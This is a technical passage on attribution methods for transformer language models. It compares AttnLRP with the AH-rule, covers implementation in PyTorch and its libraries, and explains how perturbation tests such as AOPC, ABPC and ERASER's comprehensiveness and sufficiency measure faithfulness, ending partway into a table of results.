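The argument for AttnLRP is that attention weights depend on the input, and some words affect the output mainly through those weights. If a model is asked how high an expedition climbed in 1922, the year helps determine which height it copies from the article. In an attention head that makes this selection, the AH-rule assigns relevance to the height but none to the year for its part in the selection. Achtibat and colleagues add that the AH-rule makes it impossible to explain neurons inside the queries and keys, which matters to people who study a network's internals.

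Their illustration uses that question. The model had written that the 1922 expedition reached "8," and they explained the next digit. AttnLRP gave the highest score to the correct token in the article. The AH-rule gave a lot of relevance to the marker that opens the text, and some to words such as "Context" and "attracts". This single example mostly shows plausibility. AttnLRP's higher scores in removal tests are better evidence of faithfulness.

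Ali and colleagues base their argument for the AH-rule on conservation. Without the rule, the explanation can give some attention heads more or less than their share of the output. If the attention weights, normalization divisors and gates are held constant, the rest of the network is linear in the embeddings. Each token's score is then exactly the amount by which the output would fall if its embedding were set to zero while those quantities stayed fixed.

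Deleting a token changes the attention weights. Deleting the first token in the example gives the second all the attention and raises the output from 2.6 to 5. The AH-rule gave the first token the higher score, 1.6, which implies that deleting it would lower the output. AttnLRP gives it 0.8 through its value and −0.17 through its key, for a total of 0.63. This is closer to the true effect but still has the wrong sign.

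AttnLRP shares a weakness with gradient-times-input that the AH-rule avoids. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the output unchanged, but AttnLRP's scores for the logits become −2.73 and 2.4. Half of each score goes to the corresponding key, so the first token's total falls to −0.57 and the second's rises from 0.5 to 1.7, which reverses their ranking. Such an offset arises when all the tokens' vectors share a component that the query matches. How much this matters in practice depends on how large these offsets are in real attention heads.

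A second problem occurs in heads that attend to a single token. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the derivative of the softmax is zero, so the constant absorbs all the relevance assigned to the weights, which is half of the head's relevance. The other half still reaches the token through its value, which is why Achtibat and colleagues regard saturation as a problem mainly for softmaxes outside attention.

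Every AttnLRP entry in the table is half the corresponding gradient-times-input entry, and within a single attention layer this ratio holds down to the logits. Over a whole block the ratio varies, because relevance on the residual path bypasses the attention layer and is not halved, while relevance through the query and key is halved twice. Compared with gradient-times-input, AttnLRP therefore gives more weight to what a token carries in the residual stream, less to what it passes on as a value, and even less to its effect on attention.

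### Gated layers and the grouping of products

Llama models also multiply neurons together in their feed-forward layers. Each layer computes two vectors from its input. It applies SiLU to one of them, the gate, and multiplies the result by the other vector, entry by entry. If an entry of the gate is 1 before SiLU and the matching entry of the other vector is 4, SiLU turns the 1 into 0.73, and the product is 2.92.

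Suppose a gated MLP unit multiplies a value of 4 by SiLU(1) ≈ 0.73, so its output is 2.92. Gradient-times-input assigns 2.92 to the value and 3.71 to the gate input, which add up to more than twice the output. LRP with the half-rule for the product and the identity rule for SiLU assigns 1.46 to each. LRP that treats the gate as a constant assigns all 2.92 to the value and none to the gate input. Both LRP options conserve relevance, so conservation is not a reason to prefer either one.

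Achtibat and colleagues support equal splitting with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Each factor gets the average of what it adds across every order in which the factors could be introduced. If missing factors are set to zero, the product stays zero until the last factor is introduced, so that factor adds the entire amount. Each of two factors comes last in half of the orders, so each gets half.

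For three factors, the same argument gives each a third. If $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$ and $x_3 = 4$, the product is 24 and each factor should get 8. But computers usually multiply two numbers at a time. If the code computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the half-rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, which is then split into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. If the code computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each.

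| Computation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Gradient-times-input, any grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

All three LRP results conserve relevance and explain the same function at the same point. They differ only because the code groups the operations differently. Gradient-times-input doesn't depend on the grouping, since a function's derivatives are the same however it is written.

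The dependence matters because SiLU is itself a product. If the code calls a built-in SiLU function, it is likely to be handled with the identity rule, which gives $z$ all the relevance. If the code writes out $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, a tool that applies the half-rule to every multiplication sends half of the relevance into the sigmoid. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so it raises the same question about constants as the softmax. Anyone who reports LRP scores for a gated model should state how they treated the gate, since the name "AttnLRP" or "LRP" alone may not specify it.

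### Implementing the rules with detach()

PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, has a function called `detach()` that keeps a tensor's value but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. Ali and colleagues point out that adding it in the right places and then running ordinary gradient-times-input produces LRP with their two rules. The same trick covers the identity rule for SiLU, and a small helper function covers the half-rule:

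```python
def half(t):                     # same value, half the gradient
    return 0.5 * t + 0.5 * t.detach()

# root-mean-square normalization, LN-rule
y = scale * x / rms(x).detach()

# SiLU, identity rule
a = z * sigmoid(z).detach()

# gated feed-forward layer, half-rule
h = half(a * u)

# attention, AH-rule
out = softmax(s).detach() @ v

# attention, AttnLRP (replaces the AH-rule)
s = half(q @ k.T / sqrt(d))
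out = half(softmax(s) @ v)

# attribution
f = logits[negative] - logits[positive]
f.backward()
scores = (emb * emb.grad).sum(-1)
```

The sketch leaves out the mask that stops positions from attending to later ones. If layer normalization subtracts the mean, the code should do that first and keep the subtraction in the backward pass. Linear layers and residual additions need no change, because their derivatives are already the coefficients of the 0-rule.

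This version also avoids most divisions by small numbers, because the backward pass computes the ratio $g$ directly. An explicit program stores relevances and divides each one by its neuron's activation, so it needs $\varepsilon$ whenever an activation is close to zero. Ali and colleagues expect the AH-rule and LN-rule to run at least as fast as plain gradient-times-input, because the backward pass has fewer paths to follow.

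Many models compute attention in one fused operation that never exposes the attention weights, so a researcher who wants to detach them must first switch the model to a plain implementation. The lines above are also easy to combine incorrectly. The AH-rule passes the full gradient to the values, while AttnLRP passes half to the values and half to the weights. Detaching the weights and also applying `half` would give the values in the example relevance of 0.8 and 0.5 and lose the remaining 1.3.

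### Libraries

Achtibat and colleagues published the LXT (LRP eXplains Transformers) library with AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues describe its February 2025 version as highly specialized, because it overwrites PyTorch's backward function for every layer. Their faster and simpler alternative computes AttnLRP as a modified gradient-times-input, as the sketch above does.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) lists the models that LXT supported in December 2025: Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Each needs its own modified copy of the model's code. To explain a newer architecture, someone would have to write another copy and choose a rule for each new kind of layer.

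The DynamicLRP library assigns rules to basic tensor operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications, instead of to layers. It passes relevance back along the graph of operations that PyTorch records for computing gradients, so the model doesn't need to be changed. Its rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in the graphs of 15 text, image and sound models.

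The graph doesn't hold every value LRP needs. To divide the relevance of a sum $a + b$, LRP needs the values of $a$ and $b$, but PyTorch doesn't store them because the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on them. When DynamicLRP reaches such an operation, it creates a placeholder called a promise. It continues down the graph until it finds a stored value, recomputes the missing values from there, and completes the postponed step.

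Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance of a sum in proportion to the absolute sizes of its terms. In the residual example, where 5 and −3 add up to 2, the 0-rule divides a relevance of 2 into 5 and −3, while their formula divides it into 1.25 and 0.75. Every block in a transformer adds its update to the residual stream, so the choice of rule affects the entire explanation. Using absolute sizes keeps the scores small, but it credits an update that lowered the output with raising it.

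High coverage means that DynamicLRP can run on a model, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. Lee and Millan Arias tested score quality on two text models, RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, and two image models. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models appear only in the coverage count, and the largest of them has about a billion parameters. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP was faster than the AttnLRP implementation (9.7 explanations per second against 6.0) but used more memory at its peak (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB).

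The rules vary in practice, even within their own experiments. They used the AttnLRP rules for Flan-T5 but not for RoBERTa, and the γ-rule with $\gamma = 0.001$ for the linear layers of both. For the vision transformer, they followed the AttnLRP specifications for the linear and convolutional layers but skipped the softmax, passing relevance only through the product of attention weights and values. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend this shortcut for vision transformers when speed matters, because it made little difference to their results on standard image models.

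### Checking an implementation

Buggy attribution code still produces plausible-looking scores, so the code is worth testing before use. The simplest test is to run the model on the same text with and without the changes. Since `detach()` and `half` affect only the backward pass, the logits should be identical apart from rounding. If they differ by more than that, the changes have altered the forward pass, and the scores describe a different model from the original.

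The next test compares the summed relevance with the output. With the AH-rule, the LN-rule, the identity rule and a conserving rule for the gates, the token scores of a model without biases should add up to the explained logit or logit difference. Llama models have no biases in their linear layers, so their sums should match closely. Ali and colleagues saw small discrepancies in their models and thought biases were the likely cause.

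For models with biases, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the biases to zero and checking that the relevance scores then sum to the logit. Removing the biases may make the model's predictions useless, but that doesn't affect the check, which only tests the code. The researcher should restore the biases before computing any scores to report.

The sum has to include everything that enters the first layer, including the position vectors in BERT and GPT-2. If the products for a token add up to 1.2 for the embedding and 0.6 for the position vector, multiplying the gradient by the embedding alone gives 1.2 and omits a third of the total.

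Llama models instead rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The AH-rule gives the queries and keys no relevance, so the scores omit the effect of word order on attention, even though their sum is correct. AttnLRP propagates relevance through the rotation as a linear step that conserves it, but the relevance goes to the tokens, so no score shows what their positions contributed.

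AttnLRP fails the sum test even when the code is correct, because the constants in the softmax absorb relevance. In the two-token example, the scores add up to 0.97 out of 2.6. The test still works if totals are compared before and after each layer, which also shows where a bug is. Total relevance should stay the same across root-mean-square normalization, activation functions, gated products and linear layers without biases, and change only at the softmax. Scores in the millions suggest that the program assigned relevance to a neuron with a value of zero and then divided by that value.

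Relevance can sum to the output even when the program is wrong, because two bugs can cancel in the total and some wrong rules still conserve relevance. For example, a program that gave every token an equal share of the output would pass the sum test on every input. Comparing the program's results with known answers for a small case, such as the two-token attention layer, can reveal these errors.

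## Running a perturbation test

Code that passes these checks implements its attribution rules correctly, but the scores may still misrepresent the model. A perturbation test compares them with the model's behaviour. The researcher ranks the tokens by score, removes them in steps, and records the output after each step. The researcher then summarizes the resulting curve in one number and compares it with the result for a random order. The original ranking is used throughout, because recomputing the attribution after each removal would test explanations of the shortened texts instead of the explanation of the original.

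The test comes from image recognition. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) defines it as a recursion:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\right)$$

Here $r_k$ is the item with the $k$-th highest score, and $g$ is the operation that removes it. Removing items in this order, most relevant first (MoRF), should make the output fall quickly. The reverse order, least relevant first (LeRF), should keep the output high for as long as possible.

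### A four-token example

Suppose a model gives "the film was dull" a 0.90 probability of being negative. One attribution ranks the words "dull", "film", "was", "the". Another swaps "dull" and "film".

| Words removed | Dull first: probability | Drop | Film first: probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
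| 3 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average drop, steps 1 to 4 | | 0.5575 | | 0.445 |

The last row is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For an output $f$ and $L$ steps,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(f(x) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\right)\right)$$

and higher is better. The two orders differ only at the first step, because after two removals both have taken out the same words. The last step removes everything, so it adds 0.60/4, or 0.15, to the AOPC of every possible order. A score of 0.15 on this sentence would therefore be no achievement.

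Researchers disagree about whether to count step 0, where the drop is always zero. *Analyzing Classifiers* and *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) leave it out. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes it and divides by $L+1$. With step 0 included, the better order scores 0.446, almost exactly the worse order's score without it. The choice can't change how methods rank within a study that uses the same number of steps for each, but it can mislead readers who compare scores between papers.

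### Other ways to score the removals

A MoRF curve depends mostly on whether the top of the ranking is right. To test the bottom as well, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) measures the gap between the two orders, the area between perturbation curves (ABPC):

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\right)\right)$$

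A higher ABPC is better. In the example, suppose removing "the" leaves 0.89 and then removing "was" leaves 0.86. Removing "film" next leaves only "dull", at 0.80, and the empty text gives 0.30 as before. The gaps between the two curves are 0, 0.49, 0.51, 0.48 and 0, so the ABPC is 0.296. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels the damage that any removal would do, which the AOPC counts in the attribution's favor. A low ABPC is still hard to diagnose because it can come from a poor attribution, a poor model or a poor removal method.

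Rationales need a different measure because they often have no order. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, defined two. For a rationale $r$,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the rationale and $f(r)$ is the output for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without its evidence. Sufficiency should be low, because the evidence should be enough by itself. For the rationale "dull", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Either can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the supposed evidence.

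Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are each a single point on the curves above. With the top $k$ tokens as the rationale, comprehensiveness is the drop after $k$ MoRF steps, and sufficiency is the drop after LeRF has removed all but those $k$ tokens. A rationale can score well on one and poorly on the other, for instance when two words carry the same evidence and either is enough.

Measuring at a single point requires choosing a value of $k$. DeYoung and colleagues first set $k$ to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, but *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* points out that many datasets have no human rationales. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged over several values, removing or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also call these averages, which include step 0, AOPC. Because most of the percentages are small,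 the average gives more weight to the top of the ranking than an area computed with equal steps does.

Another approach compares the attribution with the leave-one-out (LOO) scores:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x \setminus \{i\})$$

If removing only "was" leaves 0.88, the LOO scores in the example are 0.50 for "dull", 0.05 for "film", 0.02 for "was" and 0.01 for "the". A rank correlation such as Kendall's then measures the agreement between the two rankings of $n$ tokens:

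$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect agreement. Putting "film" ahead of "dull" reverses one of the six pairs and gives 0.67. Swapping "was" and "the" also gives 0.67, although neither word matters much and the AOPC would hardly change. In a long review most words have LOO scores near zero, so their arbitrary order can dominate the correlation.

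If a closed model returns only a label, the researcher can count how many tokens must be removed before the label changes. A lower count indicates a better order. In the example, the better order needs one removal and the worse order needs two.

The name of a measure doesn't settle which direction is good. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use normalized versions that divide by the drop for an input $x_0$ whose embeddings are all zero. If that drop is positive, their formulas amount to

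$$\text{NC} = \frac{\max(0,\, f(x) - f(x \setminus r))}{f(x) - f(x_0)}, \qquad \text{NS} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\, f(x) - f(r))}{f(x) - f(x_0)}$$

so higher is better for both. If the zeroed input gives 0.30, "dull" gets 0.83 on each. The maximum in these formulas also hides negative values, so a rationale whose removal makes the model more confident scores the same as one whose removal has no effect.

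### Which tokens to remove

A prompt for labelling a review contains structural tokens, an instruction and the review. Removing "positive or negative" from the instruction may ruin the answer without showing how the model used the review. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) therefore removed tokens only from the review, or from the supporting paragraph in a question-answering task. They explained that cutting into the unfinished sentence just before the answer creates artifacts. On short factual prompts, they allowed any token except the special ones to be removed.

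Restricting removal to the review also suits comparisons with self-explanations, which list only words from the review, but it leaves part of the attribution untested. If the opening marker and the instruction hold 60% of the total absolute score, the test measures only how the other 40% is distributed. Researchers can report this split alongside the result. They should apply the restriction to the random order too, which would otherwise remove parts of the instruction and look more damaging than it should.

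Removing whole words is usually safer than removing tokens. If a tokenizer splits "uninvolving" into "un" and "involving", deleting the first piece turns a complaint into praise. Removing whole words also matches the units of a self-explanation, but summing the pieces' scores can favour words with many pieces. Removing single tokens makes sense when the attribution itself is being studied and the tokens on either side of a cut form separate words anyway.

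Smaller steps give more detail but take more computation. The film reviews in *ERASER* average 774 tokens, so removing one token at a time takes hundreds of forward passes per review and per order, compared with five for the percentages. The percentages work poorly on short texts. Zhao and Aletras used the same five on film-review sentences averaging 18 tokens, where 1% is about a fifth of a token and 5% is nine tenths of one. Depending on how the code rounds, the first two steps remove nothing or remove the same token. For a sentence, removing one word at a time takes little computation and avoids this problem.

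### What takes the token's place

Deleting words works on every model, including closed ones, and leaves only real words in the input. But it shifts the positions of later words and can join words that were apart. Replacing words with a mask token keeps the input's length and word positions. This suits models such as BERT that were trained with a mask token, but many recent models don't have one.

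Changing the attention mask stops all other positions from attending to the token in any block. The remaining tokens keep their positions, and the softmax redistributes the missing token's weight among them. This comes closest to removing a token without moving the others. It requires access to the model, and it can't remove the final position, where the model computes its answer.

Jantsch and colleagues replaced embeddings with zeros. Gradient-times-input estimates the effect of this change, so only curvature in the model's output can make the score and the test disagree. But zeroing an embedding doesn't remove the token from the computation. In a Llama model, the token's key in the first block is zero, so its attention logit is zero and it still receives some attention. Its position also collects information from earlier words and can pass it on in later blocks.

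*Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* deliberately makes a similar match, testing its scores with the same masking operation that produced them. This is a fair way to check whether a method works as described, but in a comparison between methods it favors whichever one uses the same operation as the test.

Another option is to replace the token with a random one. A single draw can be misleading. For example, replacing "dull" with "superb" adds praise as well as removing a complaint. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* uses a version of AOPC that averages the drop over many draws at each step, which requires more forward passes. All these operations can produce inputs unlike the training data, so every explanation under comparison should be tested with the same operation. Repeating the test with a second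 operation shows how much the result depends on that choice.

### Which output to record

DeYoung and colleagues recorded the probability of the class the model predicted, while Jantsch and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct next token. These measures differ when the model is wrong, and a faithfulness test must use the model's own prediction even then.

Probabilities are easy to read and have a fixed range, but they hide changes in a confident model's logits. If removing "dull" halves a logit difference from 10 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Recording the logit difference avoids this, and it is also the natural choice when the attribution explains a logit difference, because the test should measure the quantity that the scores are meant to divide among the inputs.

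Jantsch and colleagues explained the logit of one token but measured its probability, which can rise even when that logit doesn't, because a competing token's logit has fallen. They acknowledge that their method does not account for this effect. In a related test on attention heads and neurons, restoring a small set of components raised the target's probability to over 140% of its original value before it fell again.

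When relevance scores are signed, a perturbation test can start removing inputs from either end of the ranking. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) tests LRP on transformers that classify brain recordings, where the sign of a single logit decides the class. In its tests of individual recordings, the most positive channels are removed first when the logit is positive, and the most negative first when the logit is negative. With text, a researcher can get the same effect by always explaining the predicted label's logit minus the alternative's and removing the most positive words first.

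Ranking by absolute score puts words with a large effect in either direction first. Suppose an attribution for "A dull story, handsomely shot" gives "dull" 1.8 and "handsomely" −0.9 for the label "negative". Absolute order removes "handsomely" second, which raises the probability of "negative" and lowers the AOPC, even though the attribution correctly scored the word as evidence against the label. Signed order avoids this penalty, but scores that come from a norm have no sign, so norm-based attributions are at a disadvantage on any text with mixed evidence. Absolute order still makes sense for maps averaged over several decisions, which is how *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* uses it.

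The choice between signed and absolute scores also affects which words LeRF removes first. With signed scores, the lowest-ranked words are those that count against the label, so removing them first may raise the output above its starting point. If the scores are absolute, LeRF starts with the words that hardly matter, and the output should stay level.

### The random order

In the example, a random order is equally likely to start with any of the four words, so its expected first drop is the average of their LOO scores, 0.145. The better attribution's first drop is 0.50, while the worse one's is 0.05, well below that average.

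DeYoung and colleagues' scores would be hard to interpret without their random baseline, which they averaged over 10 runs. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from or contradict the other, random scores gave a sufficiency of 0.487 and attention weights gave 0.583. Lower sufficiency is better, so attention did worse than chance. Its comprehensiveness of 0.105 was slightly better than the random 0.081.

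Random-removal baselines vary widely between tasks. Jantsch and colleagues report a disruption score that measures how much probability remains as tokens are removed, so a lower score means more damage. With Llama 3.1 8B, removing random tokens gave a score of 14.22 on short factual prompts and 84.44 on long film reviews. A score of 80 would therefore be better than chance on the reviews, while a score of 15 would be worse than chance on the factual prompts. Many of the words in a prompt such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" are probably needed for the answer, whereas a long review repeats its opinion.

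### Soft perturbation

A test that removes whole tokens uses only the order of the scores. Two attributions that rank "dull" first and "film" second get the same result, even if one scores them 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.5 and 0.4. Zhao and Aletras wanted the size of the scores to count, and wanted to avoid the unnatural inputs that removing whole tokens creates.

Their method zeroes part of every token's embedding at random:

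$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

The vector $e_i$ has a 0 or 1 for each embedding entry, $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and $q_i$ is the probability of keeping an entry. For soft comprehensiveness, $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so a token with a high score $a_i$ loses most of its entries. For soft sufficiency, $q_i = a_i$, so a token with a high score keeps most of them. If "dull" has a score of 0.8 in a model with 4,096 entries per embedding, it keeps about 819 entries for soft comprehensiveness and 3,277 for soft sufficiency. The normalized formulas above then apply, with the perturbed input in place of $x \setminus r$ or $r$. Zhao and Aletras also tried adding noise to the embeddings and perturbing the attention scores, but zeroing entries worked better.

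The scores must lie between 0 and 1 to serve as probabilities, so gradient-times-input and LRP scores need rescaling, and the choice of rescaling affects the test results. If an attribution gave every token a score of 0.9, the soft comprehensiveness test would remove 90% of the input and the soft sufficiency test would keep 90%. The attribution could do well on both tests without distinguishing between tokens. One safeguard is to compare it with a random baseline that shuffles its scores among the tokens, since this perturbs the input by the same total amount.

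Zhao and Aletras measured diagnosticity, which is how often each measure rated a real attribution above random scores for the same text. Averaged over five attribution methods, diagnosticity was 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.394 for the ordinary version, and 0.462 for soft sufficiency and 0.349 for the ordinary version. For gradient-times-input, the soft version raised the rate for comprehensiveness from 0.358 to 0.526. The soft versions are clearly better, but a coin toss would score 0.5. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because the maximum in the formulas turns every negative drop into zero and a tie doesn't count as a win. With rates this close to one half, soft perturbation is unreliable for judging a single explanation and more useful for averages over many texts.

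### Answers of several tokens

The procedure so far assumes one output number, such as the probability of a label. A generated sentence has a probability for each token, and perturbing the input can also change which tokens the model generates.

One solution is to test each generated token separately. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) had models continue Wikipedia biographies for 10 tokens. For each token, they computed an attribution over all the preceding text, applied the soft tests, and added soft comprehensiveness to soft sufficiency. They then averaged the sums over the 10 tokens. The preceding text includes what the model has just written, so when a token completes a name, most of its score may come from the first half of the name and little from the prompt.

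They report the logarithm of the ratio between a method's score and the random baseline's, so a method that only matches the baseline gets zero. With natural logarithms, a method that scores 0.40 against a baseline of 0.20 gets 0.69. One that scores 0.02 against 0.001 gets 3.0, even though it is much closer to its baseline in absolute terms. Large values can therefore reflect a tiny baseline more than a good attribution.

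The alternative treats a whole sentence as the output. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, removed sentences from a prompt and asked whether a chosen sentence $y$ of the original response survived. They measured survival in two main ways. For forced decoding, they feed the model the altered prompt $x'$ and add up the log-probabilities it assigns to the original sentence:

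$$\mathcal{L}(x', y) = \sum_j \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j},\, x')$$

They rescale this sum so that the full prompt gives 1 and an empty prompt gives 0. Forced decoding needs the model's probabilities but involves no random sampling. The other method, which works on closed models, has the model write a new response to the altered prompt and uses a separate classifier to judge whether that response entails the original sentence. Rezaee and colleagues averaged the results over three random seeds.

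In their version, sufficiency measures how well the generated sentence is preserved when the prompt contains only the selected sentences, and comprehensiveness measures how well it is preserved without them. Sufficiency should be high and comprehensiveness low, the reverse of the *ERASER* definitions. The difference, which they call the faithfulness gap, should be large. For several methods they selected every sentence with a positive score, so the number of sentences can vary between methods. A method that selects more sentences keeps more of the prompt in one run and removes more in the other, which tends to widen the gap even if its ranking is no better.

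The two measures of survival can rank methods differently. Rezaee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies from lists of facts, then selected facts either with their own trained interpreter or by string matching against the response. The interpreter had the larger gap under entailment (0.108 versus 0.060), but string matching had the larger gap under forced decoding (0.725 versus 0.124). Forced decoding favors methods that find the source of the exact wording, which string matching does by design. Under entailment, a paraphrase counts as survival, and a model may also restate a removed fact from memory.

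Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the standard because forced decoding favours attribution methods that themselves use the model's probabilities. Their entailment score is also flawed, because it discards the classifier's neutral label and divides the result between entailment and contradiction, even though neutral is the right label when the new response leaves the fact out. Forced decoding is the closer match for attributions that explain the probability of particular words, as gradient-times-input and LRP do.

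## How the two methods score, and where the tests disagree

In tests on transformers, LRP has generally beaten gradient-times-input, which on some large models scores little better than random numbers. CP-LRP and AttnLRP are harder to rank against each other. AttnLRP did better on Llama models, CP-LRP did better on GPT-2, and on BERT the order depends on the test. The tests use different standards for a correct attribution. Some use the model's response to removed tokens, some the location of an answer in a passage, and some the rules of grammar.

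### The first comparisons

Ali and colleagues tested LRP on seven text datasets of film reviews, tweets and dialogue. They measured how the model responds when words are replaced with "UNK", the token for an unknown word. Their activation test starts with a row of "UNK" tokens and restores the original words in order from the highest score to the lowest. The result is the probability of the correct class, averaged over the steps, so higher is better. Their pruning test starts with the full text and replaces the words with the smallest absolute scores first. The result is the squared change in the logits, so lower is better.

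| Attribution | SST-2, activation | SST-2, pruning | IMDB, activation | IMDB, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.673 | 2.16 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 |
| AH-rule only | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.911 | 0.77 |
| LN-rule only | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.935 | 0.69 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 |

SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole reviews. LRP with both rules came first on all seven datasets in both tests.

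Most of the improvement comes from the LN-rule, which treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant. On SST-2 it accounts for nearly all of the gain in the activation test and more than half of the gain in the pruning test. The AH-rule alone does slightly worse than gradient-times-input in the activation test on IMDB and in the pruning test on two of the other datasets. CP-LRP and AttnLRP both use the LN-rule, so these results are better evidence for LRP in general than for constant attention weights.

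Gradient-times-input did better here than in its later results. In the activation test, its advantage over random scores was three quarters as large as LRP's on SST-2 and more than nine tenths as large on IMDB.

### Llama 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP and tested it on much larger models. For IMDB, they trained a final linear layer on top of a frozen Llama 2 7B, which labelled 93% of the reviews correctly. For Wikipedia, Llama 2 7B predicted the next word after 512 tokens of an article. They replaced token embeddings with zeros and measured the area between the least-relevant-first (LeRF) and most-relevant-first (MoRF) curves of the logit, averaged over 4,000 texts.

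The question-answering test used Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL on SQuAD v2, a dataset where each answer is a span of text in a given passage. It measured how often the highest-scored token lay inside that span, using only questions the model had answered correctly.

| Model and data | Measure | Random | Gradient-times-input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, IMDB | Area between curves | −0.01 | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
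| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Area between curves | −0.07 | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 | Top token in answer | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 | Top token in answer | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The standard errors on Llama 2 are about 0.05 for IMDB and 0.13 for Wikipedia, so gradient-times-input is barely distinguishable from random scores on either dataset. Noisy gradients, the explanation that Achtibat and colleagues prefer, and curvature between the actual embedding and zero are more likely causes than the removal method. That method zeroes embeddings, and gradient-times-input is meant to estimate the effect of that change.

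The question-answering results are evidence of plausibility, and Achtibat and colleagues present them that way. The measure assumes that the model relies only on the answer span, but the model also has to read the question and the surrounding words to find the answer. An attribution that gave its highest score to the word "1922" in a question about the 1922 expedition would count as wrong, even if that word had the largest effect on the output. On Mixtral, gradient-times-input beat CP-LRP on this measure, an exception to the general pattern.

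The gap between CP-LRP and AttnLRP in this table comes only partly from their treatment of attention. Llama 2 and Mixtral have gated feed-forward layers, which the original work on the AH-rule did not discuss. Achtibat and colleagues had to extend CP-LRP to these layers themselves, and they chose to treat the gate as a constant. They then replaced the CP-LRP rules with AttnLRP rules one kind of layer at a time:

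| Layers with AttnLRP rules | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and gated layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Attention, gated layers and routing | – | – | 0.96 |

Only Mixtral has routing layers, which choose which of several feed-forward networks process a token. On Llama 2, about half of AttnLRP's advantage comes from splitting relevance equally in the gated layers (the half-rule). Using the half-rule while keeping the attention weights constant might therefore give much of the benefit, but the table doesn't include that combination.

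Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which weights each layer's attention maps by gradients and then combines them across layers, also did well on Wikipedia. It scored 9.79, above CP-LRP and below AttnLRP.

### Grammar as the standard

Arras and colleagues tested the methods without removing any of the input. They collected 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and used a parser to find the verb's subject. They then applied the methods to the difference between the two forms' logits and checked whether the subject received a high score. As with the SQuAD results, they used only cases that the model got right.

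The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens.

| Model | Random | Gradient-times-input | Gradient norm | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
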